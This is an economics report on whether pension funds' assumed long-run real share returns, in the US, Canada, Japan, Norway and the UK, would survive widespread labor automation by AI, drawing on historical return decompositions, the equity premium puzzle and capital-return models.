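# Whether pension assumptions about long-run share returns survive widespread labor automation

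## What pension systems assume about share returns

A pension moves income from a person's working years to retirement, and countries organize this in different ways. In a pay-as-you-go pension, the state uses today's workers' contributions to pay today's pensioners. In a defined benefit plan, an employer promises an income set by a formula, usually a percentage of salary for each year of service, and invests money in advance to pay for it. In a defined contribution plan, the worker, often with help from the employer, pays into an account, and the pension is whatever the account has grown to, with no promised income. Some governments also keep a reserve fund alongside a pay-as-you-go pension, to draw on when there are more pensioners per worker.

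Investing for a pension requires a forecast of returns over several decades, and most of the expected return usually comes from shares. Actuaries and officials mostly expect shares to earn between 4% and 6.5% a year above inflation, largely because shares did that well or better in the past. This report examines whether shares would still earn that much if AI came to do most of the work that people now do for pay.

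Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told a podcast in January 2026, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." According to *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he expects AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. He thinks the resulting abundance will give everybody an income large enough to have whatever they want, so personal savings would not affect how well anyone lives. He conceded that he is more optimistic than most.

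Later that month, Bloomberg columnist Allison Schrager, who calls herself an AI optimist and owns an index fund, replied in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026), a column reprinted by Advisor Perspectives. She considers several scenarios. If AI resembles railroads or electricity, the market rises, but probably not by enough to make up for how little Americans save. If AI speeds up invention itself, the market also does well, but people live longer and have more years to pay for, and wages probably rise for caretakers and others whose work AI cannot do. If AI disappoints, the data centers never pay for themselves, and the market falls and takes years to recover. Schrager accepts Musk's point only if AI kills everybody, and she does not think anyone should plan a retirement around that scenario.

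Schrager is right that uncertainty is a reason to save, and Musk does not say who would provide the universal income. But in every future Schrager considers in which humanity survives, the share market and the economy do well or badly together, and in the best of them many people still earn wages. She does not discuss the case that would be difficult for a pension fund, in which output rises sharply, few people have paid work, and the gains go to someone other than holders of ordinary index funds.

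### Real returns, premiums and averages

The real return on an investment is its yearly gain, including dividends, minus inflation. A fund that gains 7% while prices rise by 2% has a real return of about 5%. A return assumption is the long-run yearly return that a pension plan or projection takes as given. Some countries publish return assumptions before subtracting inflation (nominal) and others after (real), so the headline figures look further apart than they are.

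The equity premium is the return on shares minus the return on safe government debt. *What Stock Market Returns to Expect for the Future?* (Diamond, 1999) reports that the actuaries of Social Security, the US state pension, then projected real returns of 7.0% on shares and 3.0% on Treasury bonds. This implied a premium of 4.0 percentage points, and some critics thought both the 7.0% and the premium too high. Automation could raise the interest rate on government debt while shrinking the premium, or the reverse, so it is useful to consider the two separately.

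Averages need care as well. Suppose shares gain 30% one year and lose 20% the next. The average return is 5%, but 100 has become 104, and the steady yearly return that turns 100 into 104 over two years is just under 2%. That steady figure is the compound return, and it decides what a long-term saver ends up with. The gap between the two grows with the size of the swings:

compound return ≈ average return − σ²/2

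where σ is the standard deviation of yearly returns. Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF), one of the largest pension investors in the world, estimates σ at 19% for Japanese shares and 20% for foreign ones in GPIF's *Policy Asset Mix for the Fifth Medium-Term Objectives Period*. On those numbers the compound return on shares runs about 2 points below the average. For GPIF's whole mixture of shares and bonds, with σ near 10%, the loss is only half a point. So when somebody promises "6% from shares" without saying which kind of return they mean, the saver may be looking at 4%.

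### Forty years of saving

Take a worker who saves 1 unit a year for forty years, raising the amount only in line with prices. At a compound real return of r, the pot at the end is

((1 + r)⁴⁰ − 1) / r

which comes to about 121 units at 5%, 75 at 3% and 49 at 1%. The worker has paid in 40 units in every case. At 5%, then, two thirds of the pot comes from returns, and at 1% less than a fifth does. Somebody who planned on 5% and got 3% would have had to save 1.6 units a year to reach the same pot, and at 1% nearly 2.5 units. All of this presumes forty unbroken years of pay, which widespread automation may not leave.

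A pension has to replace a salary, so for a saver who contributes a fixed share of a rising wage, the key figure is how far the return exceeds wage growth. If the return and wage growth are both 3% a year, someone who saves a tenth of their pay for forty years ends up with four years of final salary, regardless of how much more that salary buys than their first one did.

### American employers' plans

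State and local governments in the US run defined benefit plans for teachers, police officers and other staff. Plan trustees use the return assumption both to forecast what the plan's money will earn and as a discount rate, the rate at which actuaries convert a pension due decades from now into a sum owed today. A payment of 100 due in twenty years counts as a debt of 26 at 7%, 31 at 6% and 38 at 5%. Lowering the assumption by a percentage point therefore increases the reported debt immediately, even though the promised pensions have not changed.

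Financial economists have long objected to discounting public pensions at the expected return on shares. They argue that a pension the government must pay whatever happens is like a bond and should be discounted at a bond's rate, and that doing otherwise makes it look less expensive than it is. Defenders answer that a state does not go out of business, so it can wait for returns to recover to their long-run average. That defense depends on the average being stable, which automation puts in doubt.

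Investment earnings provide most of the money for public pensions. NASRA's *Public Pension Plan Investment Return Assumptions* (2024), from the association of state retirement administrators, explains that a lasting shortfall in those earnings has to be covered by higher contributions, lower benefits or both. The average assumed return fell from 8.1% when the Great Recession hit to 6.9% in the Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that tracks these plans, put the median at 7.0% in June 2026 and considers even 6.9% too optimistic. These assumptions cover whole portfolios, including bonds that yield less than 7%, so the trustees must be counting on more than 7% from the rest.

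Randazzo estimates in *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions* that public plans already have at least 8% to 10% of their assets, or $500 billion to $600 billion, in about fifty listed AI-related companies. Few trustees chose this exposure, which grew as those companies came to dominate the market that the plans buy. Market falls can quickly reduce plans' funding levels. The actuarial firm Milliman's *Public Pension Funding Index April 2026* (2026) reports that the assets of the 100 largest public plans covered 87.0% of their liabilities at the end of February 2026 and 83.7% a month later, after conflict in the Middle East shook the markets.

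Private companies with defined benefit plans instead discount their liabilities at the yields on high-quality corporate bonds, so their expected return on assets does not affect the size of those liabilities. For the 100 large corporate plans in Milliman's *Pension Funding Index September 2026* (2026), the discount rate was 6.00% at the end of August, up from 5.53% a year before. Partly because of that rise, the plans had more assets ($1,299 billion) than liabilities ($1,158 billion). The same companies expect their assets to earn 6.61% a year, according to Milliman's *Pension Funding Index July 2026* (2026).

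The two rules would make the same AI boom look quite different in the accounts. If automation raised interest rates and lowered share prices, a company's pension debt would shrink while its plan's shares lost value, and the plan might end up about as well funded as before. A city's pension debt would stay the same until the trustees changed their return assumption, so the loss on its shares would leave its plan worse funded.

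### Reserve funds in Canada, Japan and Norway

Of the official figures, Canada's has the clearest explanation of how it was derived. The Canada Pension Plan is a compulsory earnings-related pension with a large investment fund. It has a base plan and an additional plan, which the government has been phasing in since 2019. The Office of the Chief Actuary's *Actuarial Report (32nd) on the Canada Pension Plan* (2025) projects both over 75 years, assuming an average real return of 4.05% for the base plan and 3.53% for the additional plan, whose fund holds more bonds.

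The actuaries expect listed shares to return 4.2% a year after inflation, before costs. They start with the cash that companies in developed markets pay out in dividends and share buybacks, which is 3.1% of the share price a year. They then add 0.9% for earnings growth, using growth in GDP per head as a stand-in, to get 4.0%. Emerging-market shares are riskier, so the actuaries add another point for those, which brings the return on a portfolio with 15% in emerging markets to 4.2%. They assume that changes in how highly investors value a dollar of earnings have no effect on returns over so long a period. Their equity premium is 2.2 points, because they expect long-term federal bonds to yield 2.0% after inflation in the long run. That premium is little more than half of what their American colleagues used in 1999.

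Automation could change every part of this sum. GDP per head might grow far faster than 0.9%. Companies might pay out less cash because they are spending it on machines. Earnings per share might grow faster than GDP per head if profits became a larger share of income, or slower if new firms took profits from existing ones. The actuaries do test a lower return (2.45%) and a higher one (5.65%) for the base plan, and a panel of three independent actuaries found their methods and assumptions reasonable, according to the Office of the Chief Actuary's *Independent review supports 32nd Actuarial Report on the Canada Pension Plan*.

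The Canadian government is already relying on these return assumptions to propose lower contributions. In spring 2026 it proposed cutting the base contribution from 9.9% to 9.5% of covered earnings from 2027. The Office of the Chief Actuary's *33rd Actuarial Report supplementing the Revised 32nd Actuarial Report* (2026) used the same assumptions and confirmed that the lower rate is enough. In its projection, investment income rises from 37% of the base plan's revenue in 2025 to 56% in 2100.

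Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare sets the return target for the country's public pension fund, GPIF, relative to wages. Its March 2025 directive, *Government Pension Investment Fund Medium-Term Objectives* (2025), requires GPIF to earn 1.9 percentage points a year more than nominal wage growth, with as little risk as possible, through March 2030. Japan calls this margin over wages the "real" return, a term that usually means the return above price inflation. From 2006 to 2023 the fund beat wage growth by 4.55 points a year. It holds a quarter of its money in each of Japanese bonds, foreign bonds, Japanese shares and foreign shares, and it estimates a 42% chance of earning less than wage growth in any single year.

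GPIF tested the target in four economic scenarios, ranging from high growth to no growth. Its expected nominal return on Japanese shares is 7.5% in the best scenario and 4.0% in the worst, while nominal wage growth is 4.0% in the best and 0.5% in the worst. In all four, the expected return exceeds wage growth by 3.5 percentage points for Japanese shares and 4.1 points for foreign shares. The scenarios therefore all assume that share returns and wage growth rise and fall together, as they have tended to do in Japan over the past thirty years. That link would break if AI left few people in work. GPIF might then beat its target easily, because the target is measured against wage growth, even as the contributions that fund most of the pensions largely disappeared.

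Norway's Government Pension Fund Global holds the state's oil money and has no individual pensions to pay, so its return assumption works as a spending rule. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance expects a 3% real return from a portfolio with 70% in shares, and over time the government may spend about that percentage of the fund each year. The figure was 4% in 2001, and the ministry lowered it starting with the 2018 budget. The fund was worth NOK 21,268 billion at the end of 2025, so a one-point change in the assumption would change permitted spending by about NOK 213 billion a year. Transfers from the fund cover about 27% of the central government budget in 2026. If 3% proved too high, Norway would be spending the fund's capital for years before anyone could be sure, because a single year's return, such as the 15.1% in 2025, is weak evidence of the long-run average.

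### US Social Security and the reformers

Social Security is a pay-as-you-go system whose reserve holds only special Treasury bonds, so under present law share returns have no direct effect on its benefits. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* puts the reserve at $2,561 billion at the end of 2025 and projects that it will run out in 2034.

The assumed return on shares greatly affects plans to change the law. Senators Bill Cassidy and Tim Kaine want the government to borrow $1.5 trillion, invest it in shares and other risky assets for 75 years, borrow another $25.1 trillion to keep paying benefits in the meantime, and repay all of it from the fund. They assume that shares will return 8.9% a year, in line with the past, or about 6.5% after inflation (Fortune, 2026). The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College (2026) simulated the plan and found that the fund fails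 to cover the borrowing in most outcomes even at the senators' assumed return, and that the success rate drops dramatically at lower returns. A likely reason is that a volatile fund's typical outcome is below its average outcome.

Social Security's actuaries have lowered their assumed real return on shares since 1999, from 7.0% to 4.8%. The Social Security Administration's *Detailed Single Year Tables* use the lower figure to estimate the effect of putting 40% of the reserves into shares. At that return, the investment would close only 0.36 percentage points of the 75-year funding gap, which the trustees put at 3.82% of taxable payroll in 2025. In the forty-year savings example, 7.0% produces a pot of 200 units, the senators' 6.5% produces 176, and 4.8% produces 115.

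### Projections for individual savers

The holder of a defined contribution account is not owed any particular return. Return assumptions are used only in the forecasts that providers and online calculators show, and savers may mistake those forecasts for promises and save too little. The UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, limits what providers may show. Under rules that took effect in April 2014, they had to illustrate a pension at no more than 2%, 5% and 8% a year in nominal terms. With inflation at 2%, those rates are 0%, 3% and 6% real, and would give the forty-year saver pots of 40, 75 and 155 units before charges. It is right to show a wide range, but many people will look only at the middle number.

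The table gives the official return assumptions in both nominal and real terms. Where the source gives only one, the other is calculated by adding or subtracting inflation of 2.4% for the US (the Social Security Trustees' long-run assumption) and 2% for Canada, Norway and the UK.

| System | What the figure describes | Nominal | Real | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state and local plans | Whole portfolio; also the discount rate | 6.88% | about 4.5% | June 2026 |
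| US corporate plans | Whole portfolio | 6.61% | about 4.2% | July 2026 |
| US corporate plans | Discount rate, from bond yields | 6.00% | about 3.6% | August 2026 |
| Canada Pension Plan, base | Whole portfolio | about 6.1% | 4.05% | November 2025 |
| Canada Pension Plan | Listed shares only | about 6.2% | 4.2% | November 2025 |
| Japan's GPIF, growth scenario | Whole portfolio: wage growth plus 1.9 points | 5.4% | 3.4% | March 2025 |
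| Japan's GPIF, repeat of past thirty years | Whole portfolio: wage growth plus 1.9 points | 3.2% | 2.4% | March 2025 |
| Norway's oil fund | Whole portfolio, 70% shares | about 5% | 3% | March 2026 |
| US Social Security, actuaries' reform option | Shares only | about 7.2% | 4.8% | Phased in 2026–2040 |
| US Social Security, Cassidy-Kaine plan | Shares only | 8.9% | about 6.5% | 2026 |
| UK projections, middle rate | Ceiling for illustrations | 5% | about 3% | Rules of April 2014 |

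## Where past share returns came from

Canada's actuaries forecast share returns by adding payouts and growth. With changes in valuation included, the same method measures how much each source contributed to past returns, and some of those sources cannot last.

A share pays its owner a dividend, and its price changes. Fama and French (2001), in *The Equity Premium*, start from this and write the average return as the average dividend yield (the year's dividend as a percentage of the starting price) plus the average capital gain. The capital gain has two sources of its own, because a share's price equals its earnings times the price-earnings ratio, which is what investors pay for a dollar of yearly earnings. After inflation, then:

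real return ≈ dividend yield + growth in earnings per share + change in the price-earnings ratio

If a share yields 3%, its earnings rise by 2% and its price-earnings ratio goes from 20 to 20.2, the owner has made about 6%.

Dividends can continue indefinitely, and so can growth if the economy keeps growing, but valuations cannot rise forever. A price-earnings ratio that rose by 1% a year would double every seventy years, and buyers would eventually refuse to pay more. Fama and French therefore estimated the return investors could reasonably have expected from dividends and growth alone. For 1951 to 2000, they got an equity premium of 2.55 percentage points a year using dividend growth and 4.32 using earnings growth, while investors actually received 7.43. They concluded that most of the gap was a one-time gain that arose because investors came to accept lower returns and so paid higher prices.

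### The record since 1900

The *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) puts the compound real return on US shares at 6.6% a year from 1900 to 2025, against 1.6% for long government bonds and 0.5% for Treasury bills (short-term government debt). Shares also did better than bonds and bills in all 21 countries with unbroken records.

Shares outside the US did less well. World shares, including American ones, returned 5.2% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2024, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *stocks have far outperformed over the past 125 years* (2025). Since 2000 they have returned only 3.5%. They still beat bills by 4.3 points a year in that period, but only because bills lost about 0.8% a year after inflation. The worker in the forty-year savings example would end up with 180 units at the American rate, 127 at the world rate since 1900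 and 85 at the world rate since 2000.

Roger Ibbotson and Peng Chen applied the three-part split to US shares from 1926 to 2000. In *Classic Research*, LeCompte reports that they found shares returned 10.70% a year before inflation, with the rising price-earnings ratio supplying 1.25 points of that. *The Worldwide Equity Premium* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2006) makes a similar split for the US and the world, using dividends per share instead of earnings. The table gives approximate figures in percentage points a year, after inflation.

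| Market and period | Dividend yield | Growth per share | Change in valuation | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1926–2000 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 7.4 |
| US, 1900–2005 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 6.5 |
| World, 1900–2005 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5.7 |

Dividends supplied between three fifths and three quarters of the return in every row. Growth in earnings or dividends per share, where one would look for the effect of a century of invention, never supplied more than a quarter. Older data show a similar pattern. *Revisiting the Equity Risk Premium* (Siegel and McCaffrey, 2023) records a 2021 forum of investment researchers at which the fund manager Robert Arnott calculated that real dividends per US share had grown only 11-fold in 221 years, or about 1.1% a year. Valuations tripled over the same period, which added another 0.5% a year.

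People buying shares now get a lower dividend yield than past investors did. Arnott put the US yield at 1.3% in 2021 and forecast a real return of 2.9% a year over the following decade if valuations stayed the same, or −0.8% a year if they went halfway back to their old norms. Ibbotson objected that the dividend yield understates the cash American companies hand over to shareholders, because they have increasingly bought back shares instead of paying dividends since a change in the law around 1980. Arnott thinks that new share issues more than cancel the buybacks.

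Neither method is much use for timing the market. Nobody at the first of these forums, in 2001, expected shares to do worse than safe debt over the next ten years, but real share prices fell by 1.1% a year. In the decade after the second forum, in 2011, they rose by about 11% a year.

### Markets that survived

Most research on share returns uses data from the US, an unusually successful market that now makes up 62% of the value of the world's shares. Dimson and colleagues say that predicting future returns from US data is like estimating an ordinary company's return from Microsoft's record.

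Older databases had worse problems. For 1919 to 1935, a widely used index of British shares tracked thirty companies that its compilers had chosen from the largest of 1935, so it included only firms that had already succeeded. When Dimson and colleagues corrected this, the average premium for those years fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. They found that the most cited earlier sources for 16 countries overstated returns by an average of 3 percentage points a year, mainly because researchers had used periods for which data were easy to get and left out wars.

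The 5.2% world return includes the total losses of investors in Russia in 1917 and China in 1949, because Dimson and colleagues count both countries in their world index. But an index can recover when its investors do not. Laurence Siegel, one of the editors of the forum volume, pointed out that someone who took the last boat out of Hamburg with share certificates in a suitcase probably never got any money for them, though the German index recovered. A pension fund that holds the right companies can still lose its shares through a change of regime or law.

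The success of US shares since the 1970s has also depended heavily on rising valuations. The fund manager Cliff Asness calculated that almost all of their lead over shares in other developed countries came from a rise in the relative price investors paid for each dollar of American earnings. He accepts that the rise may have been justified, but a forecaster who projects the old return forward is assuming another one like it. Paul Marsh, one of the compilers of the long-run data, expects US shares to do about as well as others over the next twenty years. The 2026 yearbook projects real returns of 4.2% from global shares and 2.0% from bonds for today's children, according to the trade publication Investment Officer. At those returns, the same worker would end up with about 100 units.

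### The equity premium puzzle

Why shares should beat safe debt by so much is itself a problem. Shares pay well in good times, when people least need the money, and badly in bad times, so investors want a premium for holding them. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott asked in 1985 how large this premium should be. In the standard model it depends on how much people's spending fluctuates and how much they dislike the fluctuation. If dividends move with spending,

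equity premium ≈ γ × (standard deviation of spending growth)²

where γ measures risk aversion. US spending per head had varied by about 3.6% a year, and the square of that is 0.0013. To get the 6.2-point premium in their data, γ would have to be nearly 50. A person with a γ of 2 would give up about 1% of their income to avoid a coin toss between gaining and losing a tenth of it. With a γ of 50 they would give up almost 9%, which is hard to reconcile with how people behave. So high a γ would also make people in a growing economy want to borrow against their richer future, and this would push safe interest rates far above what they were. Mehra and Prescott found that plausible values which also gave a reasonable safe rate allowed a premium of 0.35 points at most. With the assumptions stretched, they later got to 1 point.

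Economists have proposed many repairs to the standard model. In some, people mind any fall from the standard of living they are used to, so a moderate loss hurts as much as a large one would in the original model. Others add a small chance of a catastrophe like Russia's or China's, which the American data happen not to contain. A third group relies on the fact that people cannot insure their wages. If shares tend to crash when workers lose their jobs, workers will want a high return for holding them. Automation could break that pattern, since the same event might put workers out of work and make shareholders rich. In behavioral explanations, investors check their portfolios too often and are too upset by each fall. Other explanations rely on market frictions. For example, young people could best bear the risk of shares because most of their working lives are ahead of them, but few lenders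 will finance them to buy any. The economist John Cochrane, quoted by Dimson and colleagues, concluded that every version that fits the numbers still needs "astonishingly high risk aversion".

Dimson and colleagues argue instead that the premium was partly luck. They found that world shares beat bills by 4.7 points a year between 1900 and 2005, and inferred that investors had been expecting only 3 to 3.5. When investors demand a smaller premium than before, share prices rise, which raises the historical average return and lowers the return that new buyers can expect. If a share's dividend grows by 2% a year and buyers require a 7% return, they will pay 20 times the dividend. If they come to accept 6%, they will pay 25 times, and existing owners gain 25%.

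Mehra has offered a reason to think that the equity premium will not vanish. Shares in small US companies beat those in large ones by 8.3 points a year up to 1979. Researchers then published the fact, investors could act on it, and the gap fell to 0.4 points from 1980 to 2020. Investors have known about the equity premium for decades too, yet it was 8.1 points over the same period. This is decent evidence that shareholders are paid to bear something they dislike, but weak evidence on the size of the premium, because much of the gain after 1980 came from rising valuations.

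### Four attempts to rule out a repeat

Diamond checked the 7.0% that Social Security's actuaries were assuming in 1999 against their own forecast of the economy. He used the Gordon formula, which is the three-part sum with the valuation term set at zero:

return = cash yield + growth

The actuaries expected the economy to grow by 2.0% a year for ten years and 1.5% after that. If dividends grew at the same pace, a lasting 7.0% return would require companies to pay out 5.5% of their market value every year. At 1999 prices they were paying perhaps 2% to 3.5%, including buybacks. If the yield was 2.5%, share prices would have had to fall by about 45% in real terms for it to reach 5.5% within ten years. Diamond argued that either shares were overpriced or 7.0% was too high. US shares fell sharply from March 2000 and did not recover until July 2007, shortly before the financial crisis, according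 to the *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2025* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton).

In the formula, faster dividend growth also raises returns. At 1999 prices, a 7.0% return was possible if dividends per share grew by 4.5% a year forever, three times the projected growth rate of the economy. No serious forecaster expected that. Rapid automation makes the possibility worth considering, but dividends on existing shares would have to grow that fast, not just the economy.

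In *Asset Returns and Economic Growth* (2005), Dean Baker, Brad DeLong and Paul Krugman argued more generally that slower growth should bring lower returns. They were writing when the US government was proposing to put part of Social Security into private accounts. Supporters of the accounts were forecasting slow growth, which made Social Security look insolvent, together with the high share returns of a faster-growing past. In the textbook growth model, an economy that adds fewer workers and less new technology needs less new equipment, so if people go on saving at the same rate, capital builds up and each unit earns less. Suppose an economy saves 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, and pays a third of its output to capital. If it grows by 3% a year, capital earns about 8.3% after depreciation. If growth drops to 2%, capital earns about 6.7%. Diamond had already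 raised the main objection, that people may save less when growth slows, which would offset some or all of the fall.

In *How the Wealth Was Won*, Daniel Greenwald, Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson model the value of the US corporate sector as depending on its output, the share of that output that goes to shareholders, interest rates and the price of risk, and fit the model to the data. They attribute 44% of the $34 trillion rise in real share values between 1989 and 2017 to income moving to shareholders, mostly from workers, and only 25% to economic growth. They attribute 18% to a lower price of risk and 14% to lower interest rates. In the decades before 1989, when share values rose much less, growth explained essentially all of the increase.

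Michael Smolyansky, an economist at the Federal Reserve, gives interest rates and taxes a much larger role. In *End of an Era* (2023), he calculated that falling interest bills and falling corporate tax rates account for over 40% of the real growth in the profits of large US companies from 1989 to 2019. He also attributes the whole rise in price-earnings ratios to the fall in the risk-free rate. His method is closer to bookkeeping, while the results of Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson depend on the structure of their model. The two papers disagree on how much interest rates mattered, but both find that ordinary growth contributed only a minor part of the rise in share prices after 1989. That is a problem for anyone who treats returns from those years as normal.

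The two accounts have opposite implications for automation. If Greenwald and his colleagues are right, something like AI replacing labor has already happened, and shareholders did very well out of it. If Smolyansky is right, an AI boom that pushed up interest rates would reverse some of shareholders' past gains. In both cases the gain comes from a one-time change in level. Thomas Philips, a finance researcher at the 2021 forum, noted that the profit margins of the large companies in the S&P 500 index had risen from about 3% of revenue in 1991 to about 12%. Another fourfold rise over the next thirty years would take them to 48%.

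### Whether growth drives returns

Faster economic growth has not detectably raised share returns, although many people believe it makes shareholders rich. Jay Ritter tested the relationship across countries in 2005 and later extended the work with Jason Hsu, Phillip Wool and Yanxiang Zhao. TEBI's *AI and stock returns*, an article from an investment website, reports their results. In 21 developed markets from 1900 to 2019, the correlation between real share returns and growth in real GDP per head was −0.31. If there were no true relationship, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in six, so this is weak evidence of a link. For emerging markets from 1988 to 2019 the correlation was 0.19, which is just as uninformative.

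Returns did correlate with growth in earnings per share, at 0.54 in emerging markets from 1996 to 2019. Ritter and his colleagues explain the difference between the two results partly by new shares, which divide a country's profits among more owners, and partly by competition. When every firm in an industry can use a new machine, prices fall and wages rise until the extra profit is gone, and the machine makes older equipment worthless. "Most of the benefits accrue to workers and consumers", they write. Technology raises the profits of existing firms only if something lasting protects them from rivals, which Ritter thinks is rare.

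Jeremy Siegel, author of *Stocks for the Long Run*, explained the same data differently at the 2021 forum. He said returns depend on how a country does compared with what investors expected, so a country that everyone expects to grow fast has expensive shares and ordinary returns. This fits the 2026 yearbook's finding that real returns tend to be higher when growth is higher and inflation lower, because growth helps shareholders when investors didn't expect it.

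Ritter's result may not carry over to automation, for two reasons. First, half of his explanation is that workers capture the gains through higher wages, and under full automation there would be few wages to raise. Competition could still pass the gains to consumers through lower prices, which would reduce profits. Second, he compares countries that share a world capital market. If one country grows fast, foreign money flows in until capital earns about the same there as elsewhere, so a comparison of countries will show no link between growth and returns. If growth sped up everywhere at once, there would be no outside money to hold returns down. The model that Baker, DeLong and Krugman used might then hold for the world even though it fails in a comparison of Sweden and Spain.

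Worldwide evidence is thin, because growth has accelerated only once. The economist William Goetzmann and his colleagues reconstructed the finances of the Bazacle Company in Toulouse, which ran a water mill from 1372 to 1946, first for grain and later for electricity. It paid its owners about 5% a year after inflation, almost entirely in dividends. That is close to what world shares have earned since 1900, although European output barely grew for most of the company's life. A single company that lasted nearly six centuries is weak evidence, and Goetzmann refuses to generalize from it, but its record suggests that a 5% return is possible without much invention.

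### Railways, electricity and computers

Share returns were mixed across three earlier waves of technology. British railway shares doubled by 1845, the year before Parliament approved 272 new lines, then lost two thirds of their value by 1849. Britain kept the railways that were built, and investors made 3% a year plus dividends over the quarter century around the boom, according to Dimson, Marsh and Staunton figures cited by TEBI.

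Railways made up 63% of the US share market in 1900 and make up less than 1% of it today. Yet a dollar invested in US railway shares at the start of 1900 had grown to $62,716 by the end of 2014, compared with $39,134 for the market as a whole. Before inflation, those are returns of 10.1% and 9.6% a year. An industry can shrink to a tiny part of the market and still reward its shareholders if they bought at low prices and collected the dividends.

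Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that American factories gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until companies rebuilt the factories around the motors in the 1920s. Share prices rose steeply in that decade and then crashed, and an investor who bought at the 1929 peak did not break even until February 1945. The economic historian Alexander Field has called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century, but shareholders did very badly because the Depression sharply reduced demand for what the new methods could make.

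How well shareholders did in the computer era depends on the end date chosen. US technology shares rose nine-fold in the five years to March 2000 and then lost 82%. At the end of 2014, investors who had bought around the peak were still behind the market. They are now ahead of it, and over 29 years technology has returned 14.1% a year against 10.0% for all US shares, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn’t equate with bubbles* (2026). But investors in the whole world market, who are closer to a pension fund's position, earned 3.5% a year after inflation in the quarter century that brought smartphones and cloud computing, less than in the century before.

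### Booth on human ingenuity

David Booth, the founder of the fund manager Dimensional, reads this history more hopefully. Booth (2026), in *AI may change the world. It just won't change how you invest*, describes the move from selling blocks of river ice to selling refrigerators as an example of human ingenuity, or people's collective ability to solve problems. He thinks AI may be another step of that size, but he is confident that it will not change how markets set prices. US shares have returned about 10% a year over the past century, before inflation. Since nobody knows which companies will succeed, he advises people to hold a broad portfolio.

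In Booth's account of prices, buyers refuse to pay so much that they cannot expect a fair return, and sellers refuse to accept too little. So if investors expect a wave of inventions, they bid prices up until the return from then on is merely fair. That return depends on how patient investors are and how much they fear losses, whether the inventors are people or machines. Booth does not say that markets reward human ingenuity, and his account counts against the worry that such a reward would end when machines do the inventing.

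Automating ingenuity would threaten share returns only if part of today's profits is a payment for scarce human talent that goes to shareholders. That is plausible for some companies. A drug maker, for example, earns more than its cost of capital because its scientists find things that rivals' scientists do not. If any firm could hire the same inventiveness from an AI supplier, competition would erode those profits or the supplier would collect them. The loss would hurt savers only if today's share prices did not already allow for it and savers did not also own the supplier. Booth's broad portfolio would give savers that ownership as long as the companies that gain are listed, but he notes that Google did not go public until 2004.

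Even a permanent end to growth in earnings per share would cause a one-time loss for shareholders, rather than the lower long-run returns people usually fear. The Canadian actuaries' figures for developed markets are a 3.1% cash yield plus 0.9% growth, or 4.0% in total. If that growth stopped and investors still required 4.0%, share prices would fall by a little over a fifth, until the cash yield was 4.0%. Everyone who owned shares on that day would be poorer, but a worker who began saving the day after would still earn 4.0% a year.

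## What automation does to the return on capital

The return investors consider fair on shares, in Booth's sense, depends partly on what else their money could earn. If a new machine costing 100 brought its owner 15 a year, investors would not accept a 5% return on shares, and companies would keep buying machines until an additional one earned only what investors required. The return on capital is what one more unit of capital adds to yearly output, after depreciation, as a percentage of its cost. Capital here means anything people have built for use in production, such as machines, offices, software and data centers.

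A rough figure for today takes three numbers. Owners of capital receive about a third of national income, the capital is worth about three years of output, and about 5% of it wears out each year. So

return on capital = capital share ÷ (capital ÷ yearly output) − depreciation

which is 1/3 ÷ 3, or 11%, less 5%, or about 6%. The figure is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put the capital share in US business at 42% in 2023 and start their projections with capital worth 2.5 years of output. Those numbers give nearly 12%. Some of that income may be profit from market power, in which case one more machine would earn less than the average one does.

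Automation raises the capital share, because machines do work that firms used to pay people for. That makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it, and capital grows relative to output. Suppose the share rises from a third to a half and depreciation stays at 5% a year. If capital is still worth three years of output, the return rises from 6% to almost 12%. If people go on investing until capital is worth four and a half years of output, the return falls back to 6%. Economists mostly disagree about which will rise by a larger proportion, the capital share or the ratio of capital to output.

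### How easily machines replace workers

Whether returns hold up as capital accumulates depends on how well machines can do without workers. Economists summarize this with the elasticity of substitution, written ε here. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using capital, firms respond by using ε% more capital per worker. The constant-elasticity production function builds this into a formula for output:

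Y = [a·K^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−a)·L^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, and a is a weight between 0 and 1 that measures how much capital matters. One more unit of capital then adds

return before depreciation = a·(Y/K)^(1/ε)

As capital piles up while the number of workers stays the same, output per unit of capital falls, and the return falls with it. With ε below 1, workers are indispensable. Their number puts a ceiling on output, and the return on yet another machine falls toward zero. With ε above 1, machines can produce something on their own, and the return falls only as far as a floor:

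floor = a^(ε/(ε−1))

If a is 0.4, the floor is 0.4², or 16%, at an elasticity of 2, and 0.4³, or 6.4%, at an elasticity of 1.5. The table shows the return before depreciation as it falls. Units are chosen so that one unit of capital and one of labor produce one unit of output, so the 40% in the top row is only a starting point and does not estimate today's return.

| Capital per worker | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2 |
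|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 8 | 1.5% | 11.5% | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| 64 | 0.03% | 3.3% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| 1,000 | about 0% | 0.6% | 8.5% | 16.8% |
| Without limit | 0% | 0% | 6.4% | 16% |

Small changes in the elasticity move the floor a long way. At 1.3 it is under 2%, and at 3 it is 25%.

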